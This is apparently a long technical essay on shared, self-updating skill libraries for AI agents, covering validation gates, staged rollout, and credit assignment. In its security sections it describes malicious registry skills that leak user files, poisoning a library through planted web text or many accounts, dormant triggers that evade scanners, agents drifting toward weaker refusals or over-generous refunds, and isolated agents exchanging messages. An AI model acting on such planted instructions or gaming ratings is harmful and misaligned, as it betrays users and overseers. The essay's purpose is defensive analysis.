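*LatticeMind* (2026) describes a system that applies different rules to different kinds of conflict. When several proposals are each locally valid but compete for the same resource, the system keeps them all visible and plans again. A library could similarly keep both exchange-rate rules and state when each applies.

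But somebody has to work out the right condition. The sessions from Munich and Tokyo show that the two companies differ, and an agent might wrongly conclude that the payment date is correct for all invoices in yen. The next Japanese company might want the opposite. A condition also helps only if an agent can check it, and an invoice doesn't show a company's accounting policy. Each condition also divides the evidence, so 20 sessions that would have supported one rule may become only ten for each of two rules.

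At least one product already has to deal with such conflicts. In August 2026, Tencent released a test version of Team Memory, which lets a team's agents read from a common store. According to Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, the store holds facts and preferences from conversations, skills drawn from completed work, linked pages made from documents, and a map of the team's code. New items are private until someone shares them, and Team Memory tracks each item's owner, version and status.

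Kerner found nothing in the documentation about how to correct or expire a fact after other agents have used it, or about what happens when two agents' memories disagree. Several software practitioners had raised the same questions within hours of the launch. One asked which memory should take precedence when two colleagues' agents have written contradictory facts about the same code, and another pointed out that a wrong fact now reaches every teammate's agent instead of just one. These were first reactions to an announcement, and nobody reported a failure. Tencent may have procedures that it hasn't documented. Still, a team that adopts the product would need to decide who settles such conflicts.

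Correcting a library entry doesn't correct the work that agents have already done with it. If the entry gave the wrong layout for a bank's export for a week, someone has to recheck the reconciliations that used it. The service can find those reconciliations only if it recorded which version of the entry each session used, which means keeping more records about its customers.

### Tools change and entries go stale

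An entry can become wrong without anyone editing it. If the bank moves the invoice number from the sixth column of its export to the seventh, the old skill still loads normally, but agents that follow it read the wrong column.

In *Repo2Skill-Evo*, Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this "silent staleness". They wrote skills for using 57 software projects and tested whether agents could update the skills after a new release. Over 105 releases, a median of 92 lines per set of skills became wrong. Each agent received the full list of software changes, so it didn't have to notice them itself.

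Duan and colleagues scored the agents with the F1 measure, which is high only if an agent changes most of the stale lines and few others. The best of six models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 69.7%. GPT-5.4 found more of the stale lines than any other model (74.6%), but only 55.7% of the lines it changed were stale. Newer models may do better. They deliberately chose releases that made skills stale, so their results measure how hard the repair is, but not how often a library needs it.

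The library could give every entry an expiry date. Suppose each entry has a 2% chance of going stale in any month. After a year, about 78% of entries would still be correct, so deleting them all would remove almost four good entries for every bad one. Retesting entries when they expire would keep the good ones, but testing takes resources, and a stale entry can still mislead agents for months before its expiry date.

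Checking the conditions an entry depends on is more precise. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, present SkillGuard, which identifies the facts about its surroundings that a skill needs to work, such as a web address or a program's version, and checks only those. For example, it checks a version number in an installation command but ignores one in a comment. Simple checks that ignored this distinction raised false alarms in 40% of cases where nothing important had changed. SkillGuard raised none in 599 such cases, and with the strongest model it found 76% of the real problems.

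The checks also made repairs easier. A language model succeeded in 78% of single attempts when it was told which assumption had failed, but in only 10% when it was told just that the skill was stale. For the invoice skill, a weekly check could confirm that the invoice number is still in the sixth column. It would probably miss a change in meaning, such as the bank keeping the same columns but starting to list amounts after fees.

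### What people maintain on GitHub

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, collected 84,200 skills from 7,776 public GitHub projects, with 750,898 saved changes up to April 2026. They kept only skills with more than three saved changes, so the sample leaves out those revised least. Even so, 58.5% of the skills had changed fewer than five times since their creation, and only 4% had changed more than 20 times. Most of the frequently revised skills came with extra documents, scripts or project files, so they probably needed updates whenever the project changed.

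When developers revised a skill, the change came within a week of the previous one in 83.1% of cases. This figure may overstate how promptly developers maintain skills, because it leaves out the time since each skill's most recent change. A skill that its author revised three times in the first week and then abandoned would add only short gaps to the data.

A language model classified the changes to 5,628 of the more active skills by type and purpose. About half of the changes improved skills that already worked, for example by filling in missing details or making the skill easier for agents to find. Another 13.1% simplified skills, for example by removing repeated instructions, but only 2.4% reorganised them. These figures are approximate because the model's labels matched people's in 82% to 91% of cases, depending on the kind of label.

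Developers paid less attention to reliability. Only 35.2% of all the skills included steps for checking the result, and 49.6% included instructions for handling failures. In the active group, 4.7% of changes concerned checking and 7.1% concerned recovery. An invoice skill without a checking step might include instructions for matching payments but none for confirming that the matched payments add up to the total on the bank statement.

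Huang and colleagues also examined 876 changes meant to make skills more secure. One automatic scanner found fewer serious risks after 15.2% of the changes and more after 12.5%. A second scanner found fewer after 10.8% and more after 7.3%. Scanners miss some improvements, but the results suggest that the intent to improve security is weak evidence that an edit did so. Huang and colleagues recommend regression tests, in which an agent repeats representative tasks before and after each change.

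### Duplicates crowd out other entries

The Munich, Chicago and Tokyo agents may each contribute a date routine with nearly the same description. If ten agents do this and each search returns the five closest matches, a request to reconcile foreign invoices may return five date routines and leave out the entry about the bank that omits invoice numbers on refunds. Duplicates also split the record of how well a routine works. A routine with 100 recorded uses has a track record, but ten copies with ten uses each are hard to tell apart. Correcting one copy also leaves the other nine unchanged.

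Li observes that as a library grows, choosing the right skill becomes harder than storing skills, and lists removal, merging and better ranking as remedies. *Selm* (2026) describes a system that can add, edit or delete entries and vote them up or down, so a poor duplicate can lose influence before the system deletes it.

Votes and use counts undervalue rarely needed entries. A skill needed only at the end of the tax year might look worthless for eleven months. Merging and repeated editing can also make an entry too long. In *SKILL-KD*, one spreadsheet skill grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including repairs for individual cells in particular spreadsheets. These repairs had all passed validation, but few other tasks could have used them.

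### Updating everyone at once or in stages

When the library accepts a new version, it can send that version to all instances immediately or let different versions run side by side for a while. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) compares this with a problem in computer design, where engineers specify when one processor's changes become visible to the others, and in what order. The paper said in March that nobody had formally defined equivalent rules for groups of agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey published in June, cites a study that has since proposed a first set of these rules.

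When all instances receive library updates at once, the agents of two bookkeepers at the same company apply the same rules to the same question. But an update that arrives mid-job can leave half the month's invoices converted at one exchange rate and half at another, so each session should keep the version of the library it started with.

Updating in stages limits the damage from a bad change but delays its detection. Suppose a service runs 10,000 sessions a day, a new version spoils one session in 200, and users notice and report one spoiled session in ten. On average, the first report comes after 2,000 sessions on the new version, ten of them spoiled. That takes about five hours if every session uses the new version, and 20 days if only 1% do.

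Full and staged releases spoil the same number of sessions before the first report. If staff then need a day to investigate, a full release would spoil another 50 sessions, while a release to 1% would probably spoil one at most. But a staged release would also delay useful corrections by weeks for the other 99%. It therefore makes more sense for a change in how agents calculate totals than for an urgent repair after a bank has changed its export. All the agents in one company should be in the same group, because they exchange files and figures.

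If a new version turns out to be harmful, the service can roll back to an earlier one, but this may also undo good changes. If version 5 introduced the mistake and versions 6 and 7 fixed other problems, returning to version 4 loses those fixes.

A system that can only accept or reject changes in bulk may keep errors or lose everything it has learned. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) tested agents whose learning material contained errors of the kind that arise without an attacker. One system, ACE, wrote down every proposed rule and then chose the version of the whole rule set that did best on test tasks. In one run, ACE kept all 22 rules, including three that carried errors. In another, it went back to an empty set. Testing each rule separately would help, but it takes many more tests.

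### Does a validation gate make a library only improve?

Ma and colleagues' claim that SkillClaw's skills can't get worse assumes that the nightly comparison always picks the better version, but a small test often picks the wrong one. Suppose the current invoice skill succeeds on 60% of tasks and a proposed revision would succeed on 55%. If the comparison runs each version on 20 independent tasks and accepts the revision when it scores higher, it will accept about three in ten such revisions.

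| Test tasks per version | Chance of accepting a drop from 60% to 55% | Chance of accepting a rise from 60% to 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32% | 57% |
| 100 | 22% | 74% |
| 500 | 5% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 99% |

Whether a library improves therefore depends on the quality of the proposals as well as the gate. If all changes are of these two kinds, a gate with 20 tasks improves the library on average only if more than about 36% of the proposals are real improvements. With 500 tasks, about 5% is enough. But running 500 long agent tasks with both versions would be very expensive for a single edit.

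A small test is more informative when the old and new versions are compared on the same tasks. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) counts the tasks that only the new version solves (wins) and those that only the old version solves (losses). With five wins and three losses, the new version scores higher, but two equally good versions would produce a result at least that favourable 36% of the time. With eight wins and no losses, the chance is 0.4%. SAGE accepts an edit only if luck is an unlikely explanation, and it can weight losses more heavily than wins.

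Counting losses also reveals harm that an average hides. If a revision fixes twelve American invoices and breaks five Japanese ones, the average rises but the Tokyo company is worse off. Wang and colleagues tested an ordinary gate, which accepts any edit that raises the average, with four language models on five benchmarks. Accepted edits broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks that the skill had already solved. SAGE reduced this figure in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. A gate could avoid all breakage by rejecting every edit, but SAGE also raised the final score in all 20 combinations, by an average of 8.7 points.

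Small improvements rarely pass a strict test. Even if wins and losses count equally, a revision needs at least five wins to meet the usual 5% significance standard. If the current skill solves 12 of 20 test tasks, the revision must solve at least five of the remaining eight if it breaks nothing, or at least seven if it breaks one.

Tests are less reliable when the same tasks are used to choose a revision and to judge it. Suppose an agent writes ten revisions that all have a true success rate of 60% and picks the one that does best on 20 tasks. Its score on those tasks will average about 76%, purely through luck. *ProxyGuard* (2026) measured this effect in a different field, the release of randomised data. When researchers picked the best of 20 candidates and reused the same data to approve it, they approved an invalid candidate in 43% of trials, compared with 3% when they used held-out data.

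*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) found a similar problem with updates to prediction models. Depending on the collection of datasets, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates that looked better in validation did no better than the old model on new data, or did worse. Among updates with an apparent gain of half a percentage point or less, 38% to 64% failed in this way. A stricter gate, which chose each update on one part of the data, tested it on another and required a clear gain, reduced the overall failure rate to 1.7% or less.

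A library needs a continuing supply of new held-out tasks. If the gate uses the same 20 invoices every night, the accepted edits gradually become fitted to those invoices. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE limits the risk of error for one comparison but not for a long series of comparisons on the same tasks. New test tasks need correct answers, and in bookkeeping a person usually has to provide them.

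Requiring a revision to win on three nights, each with 20 new tasks, lowers the harmful revision's chance of acceptance from 32% to about 3%, but it also lowers the helpful one's from 57% to 18%. If an agent can instead resubmit a rejected revision until it wins, the harmful one has a 68% chance of being accepted within three nights. Running the same 20 tasks several times is easier than finding new ones and evens out the agent's good and bad runs, but those tasks may still be unrepresentative.

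A library should also be tested to see whether accepted edits help in practice. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) describes an agent that learned to use the image editor GIMP. The system repeatedly accepted edits to a skill for adding a transparency layer, yet the agent completed that task in only 2 of 35 rounds.

### Testing changes against recorded work

Real test runs are expensive, so a service might test changes on recorded sessions instead. *Dream-RSI*, by Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, uses recordings this way to improve how an agent searches for solutions to hard technical problems. The agent makes many attempts, some building on earlier ones, and the system stores each attempt with its score in a branching record. A search strategy determines which attempts to continue, how many to run at once and when to stop.

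Dream-RSI tests a new strategy by replaying the record of an earlier search. When the strategy chooses a branch, the system looks up what happened there instead of running the agent again, so one search can be used to test many strategies with little extra computation. In a task to speed up a statistical calculation, the improved strategy made 317 calls to the agent and found a program that took an average of 2,931 milliseconds. A fixed strategy made 550 calls, and its program averaged 3,587 milliseconds. The speed advantage came from one of six datasets, and the fixed strategy's program was faster on the other five.

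This kind of replay can't test most changes to a library, because it returns only results that the system has already stored. The Tokyo session records what the agent did with the old invoice skill. With a revised skill, the agent might write different code and get a result that was never recorded.

One Dream-RSI experiment was much closer to changing a library. The system improved the software around a language model, including how that software stores, retrieves and presents information. Each new version needed two real runs on each of 89 tasks. Zheng and colleagues left out a comparison with a fixed strategy because they estimated that another full search would cost over $100,000. The score rose from 72.5% to 80.9%, but the search and the final score used the same 89 tasks, so some of the gain may be luck.

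Recordings can still reduce the computation needed for some library tests. If an entry is a program, the service can run the new version on stored invoices and check the results without using a language model. It can also check whether a revised description would have brought up the right entry for past requests. For written instructions, these checks can reject obviously bad revisions, but the agent has to do real tasks again to show whether the others are better.

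## Harmful entries and the safety of a system that learns after release

No validation gate is perfect, so a shared library will sometimes accept a harmful entry. Suppose 1,000 companies each have an agent that writes its own date routine, and each routine has a 3% chance of being wrong. On average, 30 companies will get wrong dates. If all 1,000 share one routine with the same 3% chance of being wrong, the average is still 30, but there is a 97% chance that no company gets wrong dates and a 3% chance that all of them do. A library can test a shared routine more thoroughly than one agent would test its own, so pooling may well reduce the total number of errors, but it also makes much larger failures possible.

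### How far one bad entry spreads

The number of tasks that a bad entry affects is roughly

instances with access × share that load it each day × tasks per day × days until withdrawal

Suppose a service runs 100,000 instances, 1% of them load a bad shared entry each day and use it for 10 tasks each, and staff take three days to detect it. The entry then affects 30,000 tasks, compared with 30 if one instance had kept the same mistake in its private memory. If a person needs ten minutes to recheck each task, rechecking them all takes 5,000 hours instead of five.

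Releasing the entry to 1% of a service's instances first cuts the number of affected tasks to 300, if detection still takes three days. Detection may take longer if staff rely on users' complaints, as the earlier example of staged updates showed. Staged release works better when staff inspect the trial themselves, because they could check all 100 tasks that use the entry each day in the trial, but not the 10,000 a day in a full release.

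A trial can still miss rare faults. If the entry fails in one task out of 1,000, it has only a 26% chance of failing at least once in the 300 trial tasks. The trial group also has to resemble the rest of the users. If it includes no Japanese companies, the trial can't reveal that the entry misreads yen.

### Malicious skills in public registries

Some harmful entries are deliberate. Most evidence about them comes from public skill registries, especially ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw users. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, reports that in early 2026 anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there.

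The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and reported in *ClawHavoc* (2026) that 341 were malicious, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. Many of the malicious skills were disguised as popular tools, such as video downloaders, and included instructions to install an extra program that stole passwords and other data.

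Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026, *Technical Report*) at Snyk, another security company, confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984, mostly from ClawHub. They didn't have time to review every skill their software flagged.

Three larger studies similarly used software to pick out suspicious skills and people to confirm them. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covered two registries that index skills from GitHub, and *MalSkills* (2026) covered seven. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered ClawHub again in April.

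| Study | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | over 10,700 | 824 | about 7.7% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 | 400 | about 0.27% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% |

The shares differ partly because the studies used different registries, dates and standards of proof. The shares also count listings, so they don't measure how many agents loaded a malicious skill. Two accounts had published 88% of the malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues found, and one actor was behind more than half of those in Liu and colleagues' study. The high shares on ClawHub therefore mainly reflect how easily one person could upload hundreds of similar skills.

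Much higher figures usually count careless entries as well as malicious ones. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports an automated scan that flagged 26.1% of 31,132 skills as potentially risky. Liu and colleagues note that the scan did not separate attacks from developers' mistakes. Similarly, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' software found at least one critical problem in 13.4% of skills.

### Why scanners miss malicious skills

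Ordinary security software looks for harmful code, but 84.2% of the harmful features that Liu and colleagues identified were in SKILL.md files, which consist mostly of prose. Sometimes the harm becomes apparent only when someone reads the prose and code together. Zhao and colleagues describe a skill for editing presentations whose instructions require a backup at the end, which looks like good practice. The backup script, which looks like an ordinary upload on its own, leaks the user's file to an outside server.

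Zhao and colleagues' scanner translates a skill's instructions into program-like steps, links these to the skill's code, and follows data through both. In a test with equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills, it caught 95.2% of the malicious ones, and about 80% of the skills it flagged were malicious. On ClawHub, where malicious skills are rare, reviewers confirmed only about a quarter of the 2,473 skills it flagged. A library that used such a scanner to screen entries would still need people to review the flagged ones, or it would reject many harmless entries.

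ClawHub runs three scanners, but they often disagree. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 at least one scanner flagged 24,148 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked, but all three flagged only 446. Two reviewers then judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The paper estimates that the best scanner had caught 61% of the skills that deserved a closer look, and the worst 22%. These estimates apply to a pool of 276 skills that had not changed since March, so they may not hold for the whole registry. The reviewers were also looking for any serious concern, which is a broader standard than malice.

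Running a skill can also fail to reveal what it does. Liu and colleagues ran each suspected skill in an isolated environment for up to 60 seconds at a time. They later reviewed 413 suspects that they had not confirmed as malicious and found that 93.2% contained triggers that had stayed dormant during the test. Most of those skills may be harmless, but a validation gate that runs an entry only briefly could also miss dormant triggers.

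### Attacks on a library that learns from sessions

In a library like SkillClaw's, an evolver writes the entries from users' sessions, so an attacker can't upload one directly. But an attacker with an account could run sessions in which a harmful step seems to solve a common problem, and the evolver might turn that step into a skill. Someone without an account could plant misleading text on a web page that agents read, and the text would enter honest users' trajectories. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7% of ClawHub skills bring in outside content.

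Pooling means that planted text can reach every user, whereas in private memory it can mislead only the agent that read it. The SkillClaw experiment didn't test this risk, because its simulated users only worked through benchmark tasks.

Requiring support from several users makes such attacks harder, but attackers can open several accounts. Under the noisy threshold described earlier for protecting privacy, an attacker with 15 accounts would have a 79% chance of getting an entry admitted. That is little protection if accounts are free and require only a week's wait. Counting only companies whose identity the service has checked would make attacks harder, but it would also exclude many small users.

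### Agents that drift without an attacker

Agents can also learn harmful habits from ordinary work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this misevolution. In one experiment, a coding agent worked on real software problems for three rounds and stored general strategies based on its past attempts. Before the three rounds, it refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code. With the stored strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, although its weights had not changed. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

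Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience. This is plausible, because advice on fixing software covers how to finish a task but not when to refuse one. But the result comes from a single model, and any long text about completing tasks might have had the same effect as the strategies.

In another experiment, a simulated customer service agent learned from customers' ratings over 100 rounds. It behaved safely until about round 60, when it began to offer refunds too freely. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings.

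A shared library would have trouble filtering out the lesson that refunds raise ratings. Customers everywhere like refunds, so agents at many companies would confirm it. The entry would pass both a rule that requires support from several companies and a gate that measures success by ratings. Agreement among many users shows that a method earns approval, but the companies that pay for the refunds may not want agents to use it.

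Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 short histories in which a bad action had earned good feedback, such as reassuring a patient who needed urgent treatment. Given these histories, several leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the bad action in more than 60% of cases. None of the models did so without the histories. The results show that past success can easily mislead an agent, but because the researchers designed the histories to mislead, they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

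The test most relevant to a shared library concerned reused tools. In each of 25 cases, an agent did a harmless task for which it might write a tool, then a similar task with a security risk. For example, it might write a tool for unpacking files and later use it on an archive designed to overwrite system files. On average across eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. In 34.5% of the second tasks the tool was faulty, and in 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. Testing each stored tool in isolation would have missed almost half of the failures. The figures don't show how many of the same mistakes agents would have made with newly written code.

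In another example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can identify a patient. If such a tool were in a shared library, an agent at a hospital might load it without knowing that its author wrote it only for customer records.

Warnings in the prompt helped somewhat. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. In the tests with misleading histories, the average share of bad actions fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. All the models tested are now at least a year old, and newer ones may be more cautious. A service would have to test its own agents with its own library loaded.

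### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Shao and colleagues found that safety also declined when models trained on tasks they generated themselves, even if the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Related research suggests that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it.

A model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when that output never mentions the trait. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then trained a "student" model on the numbers. None of the data mentioned cats, but the student sometimes became fond of them too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and a small Qwen model, and Schrodi and colleagues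 later found it in a small Gemma model. The effect depends on the teacher and student having the same base model or very similar ones.

A network with two weights, *p* and *q*, shows how this can happen. Suppose both start at 0. How the network writes date routines depends on *p* + *q*, and how readily it flags suspicious payments depends on *p* alone. In one instance, training has lowered *p* to −1 and left *q* at 0, so that instance flags fewer payments. A developer then trains a fresh copy to write the same date routines, which requires *p* + *q* = −1. Both weights affect the routines equally, so gradient descent changes them equally and stops when each is −0.5. The copy now flags fewer payments too, although none of the routines mentioned payments.

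The argument also holds for larger networks, at least for small changes. Let Δ be the teacher's weights minus the student's, and let *J* be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights alter the outputs. The outputs differ by about *J*Δ. A step of gradient descent that reduces the squared difference between the outputs moves the student's weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The dot product of this direction with Δ is |*J*Δ|², which can't be negative, so a small enough step can't lead away from the teacher's weights, whatever the outputs are about. If the two networks have different base models, their weights differ too much for the argument to hold.

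Instances of one product normally share a base model, so they meet the main condition for subliminal learning. The risk applies to proposals in which a central model trains on what the instances produce, such as Patel's "hive mind model". Deleting harmful examples from the training data might not help, because the remaining examples could carry the same trait. An agent that only reads a shared skill doesn't change its weights, so a written library avoids this problem until someone trains a model on its contents.

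*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA. If this is right, full retraining may be safer, but it takes more compute, so LoRA is the more obvious choice for pooling what many instances learn.

### Why a test before release isn't enough

Before release, a developer tests a particular model with a particular library. If the library then changes, the results no longer describe the system in use. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the agent that refused 99.4% of harmful requests and the one that refused 54.4% ran on the same model, so a safety report on the model alone would not have revealed the difference.

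Repeating the tests after every change is difficult because entries can interact. If a library has 1,000 entries and an agent loads three of them in a session, there are about 166 million possible combinations. Li adds that benchmarks for skill libraries still don't cover safety well enough.

Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a gradual decline. Suppose every edit lowers the agent's refusal rate by 1% of its current value, a drop that a test with a few hundred tasks would rarely detect. After 60 edits, a refusal rate of 99% would fall to 54%. To catch this, the service should also compare each new version with the one it originally tested. This comparison has to include requests the agent ought to refuse, since a test of ordinary tasks might show only improvement.

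A service could also freeze the library once a month, test that version fully and release it to everyone. The test results would then apply to the system in use, but corrections might have to wait weeks, which removes much of the advantage over retraining.

Tests of a single instance also assume that instances stay separate. But in August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

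### What the law requires

Under Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence a system's later inputs. The Act calls such effects feedback loops. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing whether people qualify for credit.

For example, suppose agents screen applicants for many employers using a shared library, and an early entry contains advice against shortlisting people with career gaps. The agents shortlist fewer of these applicants, so later sessions contain few examples of them doing well in the job that would contradict the entry. If the agents had separate memories, one employer's agent might make this mistake while others kept producing evidence against it. A shared library could lead all the agents to make the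 same mistake, so that none of them produces that evidence.

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

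This exception suits predictable changes, such as adding support for new CV formats. It suits pooled learning less well, because a main reason to pool is to find things the provider didn't foresee. A provider could instead describe the kinds of entry the library may accept, the tests they must pass and the limits within which performance may change. It isn't clear that this would be enough, since the Act refers to predetermined changes to the system and its performance, and such a description leaves the content of the changes open.

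The Act also does not directly address whether a system with fixed weights and a changing library continues to learn. Such a system probably does, because the Act's introductory text describes adaptiveness as a self-learning ability that lets a system change while in use.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

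The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's 2024 guidance recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and that it state whether each change will be the same on every device or vary from place to place.

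A shared library for software that reads X-rays could probably work within such a plan if it added only settings for new scanners and tested each setting on images it had not used before. An entry for diagnosing another disease would need a new regulatory application. The EU and US rules therefore both favour libraries with narrow, predictable kinds of entry. Bookkeeping agents generally fall outside both sets of rules, so their users depend mostly on the service's own precautions.

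### Signatures and permissions

A library can require contributors to sign their entries digitally. A signature proves which account published an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the entry is safe. The most active attacker on ClawHub published 354 malicious skills under one name and could have signed them all. Signatures are more useful after staff catch one bad entry, because staff can then suspend everything else from the same source. This works only if attackers can't easily open new accounts.

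A signature also doesn't cover instructions that an agent downloads while using a skill. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills and 21% of confirmed malicious ones depended on outside material that could change the agent's behaviour. The skill for Moltbook, the website where agents post messages to each other, regularly checks for a new version of its own instructions. The site's operator could therefore change what many agents do without any new review, though Beurer-Kellner and colleagues don't accuse the site of misusing this ability. A shared library should require entries to contain everything they need, and send every update through the gate.

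Limiting what an entry may do protects more strongly against theft. A date routine needs neither the internet nor the user's passwords, so the service can run it without access to either. Many existing systems don't restrict entries this way. Liu and colleagues note that installing a skill usually gives it all of the user's permissions.

The limits have to cover everything the agent does while it follows the entry, not just the code, because written instructions can also get the agent to misuse its own access. An agent using the invoice skill, for instance, could be allowed to read invoices and bank statements but not to send files to a new address. Some skills do need broad access. Xiong and Zhang found signs of running system commands in 58% of the skills they could read, and of using the network in 57%. No permission system can stop an entry from leading the agent to use the wrong exchange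 rate, since choosing a rate is part of the agent's job.

### Recalling an entry and what came from it

Deleting a bad entry from a registry is relatively easy. By July, only 23 of the 627 malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues had confirmed were still identifiable on ClawHub. But deletion doesn't remove the copies that users have already installed. A shared library can withdraw an entry from all its agents at once if they load entries from the service at the start of each session.

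The service also has to find everything derived from the bad entry, including lessons that agents drew from sessions in which they used it. Suppose 1% of sessions used the entry, and each new entry draws on 20 sessions. About 18% of the entries written during that time would then draw on at least one affected session. If those entries appeared in 10% of later sessions, 88% of the next set of entries would have some connection to the original mistake.

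Most of these entries are probably harmless. If the bad entry used the wrong exchange rate, a note about the layout of a bank's export would still be correct. Deleting every connected entry would destroy much of what the library had learned, while deleting only the bad entry could leave its effects in the others. The service could instead suspend the connected entries, rewrite them without the affected sessions and test them again. Like deleting one user's contribution, this requires the service to have kept the sessions and a record of how they connect to the entries.

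If a service has merged what its instances learned into one set of weights, it can't suspend a single lesson. It has to retrain without the bad data or return to a version from before that data arrived.

If a bad entry has led agents to pay a false invoice or send a confidential file to a stranger, withdrawing the entry won't bring back the money or the file. A service should therefore require a person's approval before any agent using a new entry makes a payment or sends data to a new recipient.

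## Credit: which contributions helped, and what contributors are owed

The records that let a service trace a harmful entry to its source can also show where useful entries came from. The service might use these records to decide which entries to keep, or to reward the people whose work produced the useful ones. But an agent often loads several entries in one session, so a good result doesn't show which of them helped.

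### Dividing credit between two skills

Suppose agents correctly reconcile 40% of a set of difficult accounts without any skills. Adding either a skill for foreign dates or a skill for the quirks of bank exports alone raises this to 50%, and adding both raises it to 80%.

The obvious way to measure a skill's contribution, removing it and seeing how far success falls, can give too much credit in total. When two skills each raise success from 40% to 50% alone but raise it to 80% together, removing either one lowers success by 30 points. The two skills then get 60 points of credit, although together they added only 40. Measuring what each skill adds by itself gives too little credit, because each gets 10 points and the other 20 are assigned to neither.

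Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953. An entry's Shapley value is its marginal gain, meaning the rise in success when it is added to the entries already there, averaged over all possible orders of adding the entries.

| Order | Gain from the date skill | Gain from the bank skill |
|---|---|---|
| Date skill first | 10 | 30 |
| Bank skill first | 30 | 10 |
| Average | 20 | 20 |

The credits now add up to the 40 points that the skills really added. For *n* entries, the credit of entry *i* is

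φᵢ = (1/*n*!) × the sum over all *n*! orders of [*V*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *V*(*S*)]

where *S* is the set of entries that come before *i* in a given order and *V*(*S*) is the success rate with only those entries. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Skill Worth?*, note that this is the only rule with four properties. The credits add up to the total, interchangeable entries get equal credit, an entry that never changes the result gets none, and if two scores are added together, so are the credits.

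Now suppose the two skills are redundant, so that agents get 80% right with either or both. Removing either one changes nothing, so the removal test gives each zero credit. A service that deleted every entry with zero credit would delete both, and success would fall back to 40%. The Shapley value again gives each skill 20 points, because whichever comes first adds 40 points and the other adds nothing.

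The Shapley value is therefore better for dividing a reward than for deciding what to delete. It gives each skill 20 points in both examples, but deleting one skill loses 30 points in the first and none in the second.

### Estimating the Shapley value

Each extra entry doubles the number of combinations a service would have to test, so thirty entries have over a billion. In other uses of the Shapley value, such as finding which facts about a loan applicant affected a model's prediction, software can often test a combination in a fraction of a second. *SkillShapley* points out that most estimation methods suit such cases, whereas testing a combination of skill steps means running an agent.

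Sampling makes the task manageable. A service can pick some orders at random, add the entries one at a time in each order, and average the gains from each entry. Each order gives one measurement for every entry, so the service doesn't need a separate experiment for each entry.

Li and colleagues used this approach on the parts of a single skill, such as its rules and scripts. For a skill with 50 parts, they calculate that testing just 10 orders on 40 tasks would take 40,800 agent runs. This counts two passes through each order, one deleting the missing parts and one replacing them with neutral text of the same length, to separate the value of a part's content from the effect of a longer prompt. They reduce the total to about 1,860 runs, by their formula, by testing each order on only eight tasks and stopping once the score is close to that of the complete skill. As in SAGE, using the same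 tasks at every step makes a small sample more informative.

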